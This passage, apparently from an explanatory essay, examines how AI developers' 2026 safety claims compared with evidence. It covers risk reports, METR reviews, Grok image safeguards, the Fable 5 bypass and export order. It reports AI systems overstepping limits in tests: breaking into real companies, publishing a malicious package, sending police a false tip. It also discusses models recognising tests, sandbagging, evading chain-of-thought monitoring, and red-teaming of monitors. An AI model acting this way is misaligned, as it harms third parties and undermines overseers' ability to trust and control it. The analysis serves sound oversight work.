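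Whether a company reached the right answer by a good method matters most for the next model. If a survey would have produced the same answers about a more dangerous model, the company can't use it to detect one. A company that gets the right answer by a bad method also has little reason to change it.

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of them, Model 2, was somewhat more capable than the strongest released Claude, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

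The argument is more formal than in the earlier reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how it divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, so that it would affect behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

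Adding up the three gives the total. Mowshowitz points out that this formula is true by definition, but the numbers put into it can be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a misalignment that would do 1,000 units of harm, and monitoring would prevent 80% of that harm. The risk is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 10. If monitoring would prevent only half of the harm, the risk is 25.

The report makes eight claims about these quantities. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without leaving a trace in the chain of thought. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. The same problem, common-cause failure, undermined the 97% claim for missile interceptors. If three lines of defence each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that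 the model can conceal its reasoning, and this would defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%.

According to Mowshowitz, the eight claims together pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. Rating its product as more dangerous than its own argument implied is the opposite of overclaiming, but in doing so Anthropic also conceded that the argument leaves something out.

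Mowshowitz thinks the report leaves out carelessness, among other things. Its account of misalignment covers harm that a model intends, but excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. The report also argues that its list of eight ways to cause a catastrophe is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that preparing for eight particular threats teaches a company little about its chances against a ninth. A developer could test this by having outsiders devise threats that its staff had not considered when designing the defences.

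In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

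This review was lighter than some of METR's others and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That limits what it can establish about the models but doesn't weaken the finding that the report's argument was inadequate, because the reviewers had read the report.

METR returned to automated research in November with much more internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a level of capability meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious. The two judgements are consistent because a model can cross that threshold while the risk is still low. A claim that the threshold had not been crossed would need stronger evidence than a claim that the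 risk was low.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day, with its most informative evidence mostly redacted. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. METR's staff disagreed about some of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had criticised the February argument for overlooking this kind of partial acceleration.

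| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant objections |
| March 2026, sabotage | Very low | Agreed | Several weak supporting claims |
| May 2026, automated research | Very low | Agreed, on other evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |

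The reviews cover different subjects and models, so the table is not proof that Anthropic's reasoning got worse. A survey that would have been enough for a weak model may not be enough for its stronger successor. In October 2025 METR had already said that Opus 4's limited abilities made METR's other objections less worrying. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on the other three grounds, which METR found less convincing.

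### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can weaken several of these grounds at once. A model might behave well only when it recognises a test, which would undermine the claim that it will not do harm. The claim that it cannot do harm would be undermined if it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model has information about how people monitor it, it may also find gaps in the monitoring.

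Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour, and said they may do so more often than researchers believe. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests.

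Researchers can search a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognises a test, such as a remark that the task seems artificial. This gives only a minimum for how often the model recognises tests, because it may do so without writing anything about it. METR argued in its 2025 review that telling a test from real work may be too simple a judgement to need written reasoning.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a new observation, so it can be used to calculate how much the evidence is weakened. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model always passes the alignment tests.

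- If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) = 1.1%.
- If a dangerous model recognises tests and would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.90) = 9.5%.

The test result is the same in both cases. The cases differ in how a dangerous model would have behaved, which the developer does not know. The developer cannot infer this from the average rate of evaluation awareness among apparently harmless models, because a model with something to hide has more reason to look out for tests.

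A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, just as most people who know they are taking a driving test can also drive safely afterwards. Anthropic argues that such recognition, called evaluation awareness, only partly weakens its alignment assessments, and it is trying to make its tests more realistic. It also lets some staff use new models before making them more widely available inside the company. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's argument but sees value in these staff trials if people monitor them properly, because a model doing real work has no test to recognise. A developer could strengthen its case by publishing how often the same kinds of misbehaviour appeared in tests and in real use. A large difference would show that the tests were misleading, while a small one would be reassuring, though mostly about misbehaviour that monitors can detect.

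### What no failures in 1,000 trials can show

According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 and had a model check them for sandbagging or refusals. Suppose a developer runs the same number of trials of a safeguard and sees no failures.

If the trials are independent, the calculation used earlier for an interceptor's streak of hits gives the highest failure rate *p* that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time:

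*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.003, or 0.3%

By the rule of three, if a safeguard has no failures in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that limit is about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in a service that handles 10 million similar requests. The trials cannot rule out that many failures, though the real number might be zero.

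| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence | Failures in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The 0.3% applies only to requests similar to those tested. If the developer tested only dangerous requests, it applies only to dangerous requests in real use. If one in 1,000 requests is dangerous, 10 million requests would include 10,000 dangerous ones and at most about 30 failures. Someone who applied the 0.3% to all 10 million requests would get 30,000 failures and overstate the danger.

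The limit can also be too low for other reasons. If an automated grader notices only half of all failures, the limit is about 0.6% even when it records none. Trials are also often not independent. If the developer made its 1,000 requests by rewording 20 originals, and the safeguard treats every version of a request alike, it has effectively run only 20 trials, and the limit is 14%.

The developer also has to count the right things as failures. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that a model which refused every question about suicide could score well on a test of refusals and still fail people who need help. The company advised measuring both the harmful requests a model accepts and the harmless ones it wrongly rejects. It also cautioned that single-question tests miss problems that emerge in longer conversations.

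Even perfect random sampling would not show how a safeguard performs against a determined attacker, because attackers don't choose requests at random. Suppose a safeguard has a weakness that affects one request in 100,000. A developer who runs 1,000 random trials has a 99% chance of never seeing it. But an attacker who finds the weakness can use it in every request until the developer fixes it, and can tell others about it.

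A more useful measure against attackers is the time and skill needed to find a weakness. METR has published two exercises of this kind, both on internal systems for monitoring AI agents rather than the filters that the public encounters. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one of its employees and another from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had done the same to OpenAI's monitoring and also found several. If skilled people find weaknesses in three weeks, a developer should not claim that monitoring would catch a model capable of looking for them. If they had found nothing, the developer could claim only that two experts failed in three weeks, which is informative but weak evidence that a larger team or a stronger model would also fail.

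### What developers promise in advance

A developer under pressure to release a model may be tempted to decide afterwards what counts as safe enough. Companies' written safety frameworks are meant to prevent this by setting out in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them and what precautions will follow.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52%.

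Almost all the frameworks failed to state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which it would pause development. Without these decision thresholds, a company can raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" without changing any decision, and an outsider cannot tell whether a decision should have changed.

The scores rate what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company may take good precautions despite having a thin framework, or ignore a detailed one. The percentages also depend on the choice of criteria, so the gaps the scores reveal are more useful than the exact figures.

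Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 report updated two of them, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thought the new wording on research was acceptable but worried that the wording on weapons had become too narrow. He expects any developer whose model harmlessly crosses a threshold to find a way around it. He writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's looser rules as necessary for flexibility. Changing a threshold can be reasonable, because one written before anyone understood the risk may turn out to be badly placed. A developer that changes one could publish the result under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the change affected the conclusion.

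Much less is known about how safeguards perform once a model is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence limited. Developers hold the records that could improve it, including how many harmful requests got through, how staff found out and how long that took.

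## What happened when safeguard claims met release decisions in 2026

In three cases from 2026, claims about AI safeguards can be compared with how the safeguards worked. In January the social network X promised to limit the sexualised images its chatbot produced. In June the US government issued an order that shut down a model whose safeguards it no longer trusted. Between July and September Anthropic changed its explanation of why its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

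### Grok's promised limits

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can edit photographs. People can request images publicly, by writing to Grok's account on X, or privately, through Grok's app and website. Around the new year, users were asking it to undress women, and some children, in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, examined 20,000 images the account made between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people, especially women, in minimal clothing.

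On 14 January the company announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The limits applied to paying subscribers too. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026), the company also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. Read literally, the first promise covered the account on X and did not mention the app or the website.

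Officials mostly approved of the announcement. The British regulator Ofcom called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and on 26 January announced an investigation.

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested Grok by submitting fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok, in invented stories, that the person pictured had not consented, and in some stories that the person was also shy or had been abused. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results, with counts.

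| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The lower rate in the second batch may be due to chance. If the requests were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two batches.

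In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, so a warning did not reliably stop it. Warnings may still have made a difference, but the published counts don't include how many of the ten unsuccessful requests also contained one. Grok rarely refused outright. It called a request inappropriate seven times, and at other times it returned an error, gave no answer or drew somebody else.

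The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. Without this comparison, xAI could have argued that no developer can block such requests without making its image tools much less useful.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of X. By 13–14 January, the share of the account's images that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. Reuters found that the public account no longer produced the same flood of images. The AI Forensics measurement ended on the day of the announcement, so some safeguards were probably already working by then. But on the app and website, AI Forensics could still obtain far more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity. As late as 19 January, it was finding sexualised material there that appeared to show minors,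 which it reported to the French authorities.

The low share on X and the high rate in the Reuters test are compatible because they have different denominators. AI Forensics counted all the images the account made, most of which may have come from harmless requests. Reuters counted only requests that a safeguard should have blocked. Suppose users make 1,000 requests, 20 of them for sexualised images of real people, and the chatbot grants 16 of those 20 and all 980 others. Fewer than 2% of its images are then abusive, although its safeguard fails 80% of the time. A regulator needs the share of abusive images to assess how much abuse is circulating, and the failure rate to judge whether the safeguard works.

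The announcement was therefore roughly accurate about the account and misleading about Grok as a whole. It's less clear that the announcement misled the governments that lifted their blocks. Neither the Malaysian nor the Philippine regulator answered Reuters' questions, so what they had checked is unknown. The reporters were also in other countries, where X may not have applied the same restrictions. The result in Britain is harder for X to explain, because a reporter in London still obtained such images even though people there can be prosecuted for making them. Ofcom lost little by welcoming the announcement because it kept its investigation of X open.

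X and xAI did not answer detailed questions about the results. xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the same three words, "Legacy Media Lies".

### Fable 5 at its launch

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a request looks dangerous, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

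Anthropic said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic's main evidence was a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to find faults. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. ITPro reported that outside teams Anthropic had asked to attack the safeguards had not found one either.

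This evidence doesn't rule out narrower bypasses, and Anthropic says it warned at the launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), made a much stronger claim. Fable had the same capabilities as Mythos, but safeguards limited users' access to them. A reader who believed the headline would have taken any bypass as proof that Anthropic had misled the public.

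### The order of 12 June

Two days after the launch, Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, warned senior officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to remove it and had not heard of any national security threat beforehand. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises both accounts, which can both be true if the 90-minute deadline came at the end of the talks.

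On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order was the first known use of American export controls on an AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The order did not match the danger very well. As written, it left Americans with access, and if a bypass had made Fable a serious weapon, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have chosen export controls because they had no better legal means of recalling a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary reviews before release.

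Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company called the bypass narrow and objected that withdrawing models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass and that the administration was "frankly bewildered", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

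### Was the bypass narrow?

The government held that the bypass gave Fable "Mythos-level capabilities", as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's description, because a narrow bypass that works for only one kind of task can still unlock the stronger model's full ability at that task. How many tasks it unlocks and how much it adds to what attackers can already do are separate questions.

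Anthropic answered the question about added ability in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

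If these results are right, Amazon's findings were not evidence of Mythos-level ability. But the findings show only the minimum the bypass could do, because researchers can use easy examples to show that a safeguard has a gap. A better test would use tasks on which Mythos 5 does much better than weaker models. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 60 of 100 such problems and Opus 4.8 solves 20. If Fable with the bypass also solves about 20, the bypass gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. If it solves nearly 60, the officials were right. Anthropic's post compares the models only on the problems in Amazon's report.

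Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their view would count against the order, which concerned the old safeguards. But this is Anthropic's summary of what they concluded, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

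More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the order. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The letter supported Anthropic against the order but cast doubt on the company's claim that Mythos 5 does this work more effectively than any other model. If the experts are right, even a complete bypass of the safeguards would have done less damage than officials feared.

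The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have got more out of the bypass. Officials may also have had secret evidence. Semafor reported that they suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but did not give the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic disputed this and said White House officials had never raised it with the company.

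Officials could also have had good reason to act before they knew who was right. Suppose a suspension does 5 units of harm and a broad bypass, left open, would do 500. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance the bypass is broad. This argument is strongest in the first few days, before tests can show what the bypass does. It also omits the harm to defenders who lose a useful tool. Applying it to every unverified report would produce the halt in releases that Anthropic warned of.

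### What the new safeguards showed

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say whether they still believed that the bypass had unlocked Mythos-level abilities. The decision to lift the controls is equally consistent with Anthropic having fixed a dangerous bypass and with officials having overrated a minor one.

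Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies to one known technique and gives little evidence about how well the classifier would block a new one. An attacker can also repeat the known technique. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic anticipates part of this objection, saying that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs and that monitoring helps it detect and shut down attacks.

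The new classifier also wrongly blocks more harmless requests. MeriTalk reported that some routine coding and debugging would temporarily go to Opus 4.8 while Anthropic refined the classifier. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it regards the Amazon case as an intrusion into this safety margin. On that view, the original safeguards failed to block something they did not need to block, and the stricter filter now stops more harmless requests with little gain in safety.

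No agreed threshold existed for deciding when a bypass justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring bypasses on four things: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the technique. Amazon's findings would score low on added ability, based on Anthropic's tests, but there is too little public evidence to score them reliably on the other three. Developers would still have to decide what score should lead to a withdrawal, and someone other than the developer would have to check the score.

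### "Almost all of our classified systems"

The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced how the claim then spread.

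| Stage | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hearing | Rudd, to Warner | No public record of the words |
| 11 June | Warner | Mythos "broke into" almost all classified systems within hours |
| After the order | The Economist | Warner's words, quoted accurately but without caveats |
| Soon afterwards | Social media users | The NSA had confirmed a breach |
| 23 June | An unnamed US official, to the Associated Press | Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems |

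The social media version was false. The NSA's own testers, not outside attackers, had reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in its networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist piece, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats.

Warner's version is harder to judge. Finding a vulnerability is a smaller achievement than breaking in, because a tester can find a flaw without exploiting it, and other defences may block an attempt to do so. The official's later account may therefore have corrected an exaggeration, or it may have been more guarded. The significance of the result depends heavily on whether Mythos started outside the networks or with an account the testers had given it, and on how much of the work the testers did themselves. "Almost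 all" is also given without a total. The NSA declined to comment, so an outsider can't tell whether Rudd overstated the test, Warner overstated Rudd's briefing, or both were accurate.

Warner made the statement to argue for compulsory testing before release. After the order, people used it to support the order, because an AI model that can enter classified systems within hours sounds like something foreigners should not have. The statement was about Mythos, so it was not evidence about whether Fable's safeguards worked.

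Nothing in the public record shows that Warner's statement caused the order. The timing allows it, since he spoke on Thursday and the order came on Friday. But published accounts of the administration's deliberations give Amazon's warning as the trigger, and Amazon contacted officials that same Thursday. The test itself is a more plausible influence than Warner's statement, because officials who knew its results would have had more reason to fear a bypass that unlocked Mythos-level abilities. To establish this, an investigator would need the briefings given to the people who approved the order, and their dates.

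### Anthropic's first account of its test incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests, and it soon found the first three of the four incidents described earlier, in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In all three incidents, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

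| Model | What it did | When it met signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
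| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). It wrote that the configuration error, together with prompts that ruled out internet access, had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. It added that its latest model had stopped, and was cautiously optimistic that tighter controls and continued alignment work could overcome the problem.

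The explanation affects what a developer should fix. If the models would have behaved well with accurate information, sealing the test environment removes most of the danger. If they ignored evidence of real harm, the same behaviour could appear wherever containment fails.

Anthropic's post contained evidence against its explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real. Anthropic acknowledged both facts and said that Mythos 5's behaviour fell "short of ideal".

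The company had also hedged its judgement, writing "we believe" and noting that the line between the two kinds of failure was not perfectly sharp. A report for the news agency Anadolu left out some of this hedging and stated as fact that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercises (Hamit, 2026).

A separate incident soon made the explanation harder to defend. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. A configuration error could not explain these actions, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

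### The questions from Congress and the revised account

On 10 August Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of the House of Representatives sent Anthropic 17 questions. One asked whether Anthropic had tested the models' stated belief in any way beyond reading their written reasoning, for example by rerunning the models with altered evidence. This question addressed the weakest point, because the published evidence for what the models believed appeared to be that reasoning, and Anthropic's own research had found that written reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour.

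Anthropic replied by letter on 24 August that Mythos 5 had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", and that the safeguards on released models "would have prevented" the behaviour in all three incidents. It mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results. On 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient and pointed out that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance about safeguards without the logs. He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether there had been other incidents. The company found a fourth in August but has not given the exact date, so it may not have known about it when it wrote the letter.

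By then Anthropic had changed its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September it also said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own words.

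The September assessment reported the kind of experiment the lawmakers had asked about. Anthropic edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from points in the original run. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to write more about possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown only the tool outputs from the run, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that what it wrote may sometimes have been more confident than its internal state.

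The tests also removed a reason for the optimism in July. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model, the model continued the attack in most runs. It may have stopped in the original run by luck, and a single run could not have shown that newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is better evidence of improvement, but 30% is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation represents real situations.

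The assurance that released models' safeguards would have prevented the incidents was true of some safeguards but not others. According to Anthropic's tests, the classifiers that screen Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and a separate safeguard for autonomous coding work would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A customer therefore needs to know which safeguards are running.

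Under the definition used here, the July explanation was an overclaim, though a hedged one. The transcripts showed that the models had often written that they were in a simulation, but nobody had yet tested whether this explained their behaviour. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew its explanation was wrong. It says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had time only for a preliminary analysis. That was a good reason to publish before finishing the investigation, but Anthropic could have published the facts and left the cause open.

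The company also deserves some credit for disclosing the evidence that contradicted its explanation. The two affected organisations it had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. The company later published the Mythos 5 transcript and has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

It is harder to show that the July explanation changed a decision. Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests a week before publishing it. On the day the company first acknowledged the alignment problems, it also announced that outside tests had resumed, CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported. The new rules for testers were mostly about containment: sealed environments, prompts that state which systems are off limits, and monitors that can stop a run. They help whichever explanation is right, because containment matters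 more if a model's behaviour is unreliable. They do not make the behaviour itself safer, so Anthropic also changed its training and added tests for the alignment problems.

In October Anthropic disclosed further, less severe incidents, some involving government websites. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to the Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*. The October disclosures don't contradict Anthropic's September statement that its wider search had found nothing else as serious, but readers would have been wrong to take that statement to mean there were no other incidents.

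### Who could check, and who had already acted

In all three cases, people could easily mistake a narrow claim for a broader one. X had promised limits on one account, but governments unblocked the whole chatbot. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable's safeguards, and a headline said that the model had no cyber capabilities. In its July account of the test incidents, Anthropic presented what the models had written as what they believed.

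Not all the errors favoured the developer. The claims about Grok and the test incidents made an AI system seem safer or better behaved than the evidence showed. In the Fable case, officials probably overstated the danger, and people, including staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, lost a tool they were using. A reviewer who expects only companies to exaggerate, and only about how safe a system is, would have missed this.

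Outsiders could check the Grok claims most easily. Reuters used nine reporters, some photographs and 98 requests, and a regulator could have done the same before lifting a block. Checking the Fable claims required details of the bypass, which nobody should publish while the bypass still works. The government's own testers could have compared Fable with weaker models in private before the order, or within days of it. For the test incidents, Anthropic held nearly all the evidence, and it took six weeks to get from its first explanation to the September assessment. Lawmakers had pressed the company on the right point in the meantime, but it was already investigating, so they may have had little to do with the revision.

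The claimants also responded differently when challenged. xAI dismissed the Reuters findings without addressing them. The Commerce Department lifted its order but left the claim about Mythos-level abilities unchanged. Anthropic publicly withdrew its explanation and described the experiments that had changed its mind, so other researchers can dispute the new explanation too.

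## Arrangements that catch overclaims and how they fail

Someone who must make a decision before a claimant corrects an overclaim needs an independent assessor. This is a body that the claimant does not control, which examines the evidence and can publish its view.

Four properties determine how useful an assessor is. It needs the raw evidence, because a summary may leave out the failures. It needs freedom to publish, or the people deciding may never hear its doubts. Some power to delay the decision helps, since a report that arrives after a purchase can only be used to assign blame. The claimant should not control the assessor's funding or choose its staff.

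### The Pentagon's testers and Congress's auditors

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because the people who develop a weapon have an interest in seeing it pass its tests. The armed services run the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons, observes the tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The law normally bars full production until this testing is complete.

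GAO, Congress's auditor, works outside the Pentagon. It has a legal right to agency records, and its head serves a 15-year term. It can check officials' statements to Congress against those records, as it did with the misreported interceptor tests of the early 1990s, but it cannot stop a programme.

Three months after the disputed interceptor test of September 2006, the Missile Defense Agency's director told a trade magazine that the test had revealed two problems. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, programme officials later told GAO that the flight data were incomplete and could not fully validate their simulations. Congress learned from the testing office, not the agency, that the interceptor had hit its target without achieving a kill.

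Some evidence suggests that such findings change decisions. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an army anti-aircraft gun that had cost about $1.8 billion, after operational tests showed it was little better than existing weapons. GAO reports that agencies carry out 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years, but this is a weak measure of influence because advice to keep better records counts as much as advice to stop buying a weapon.

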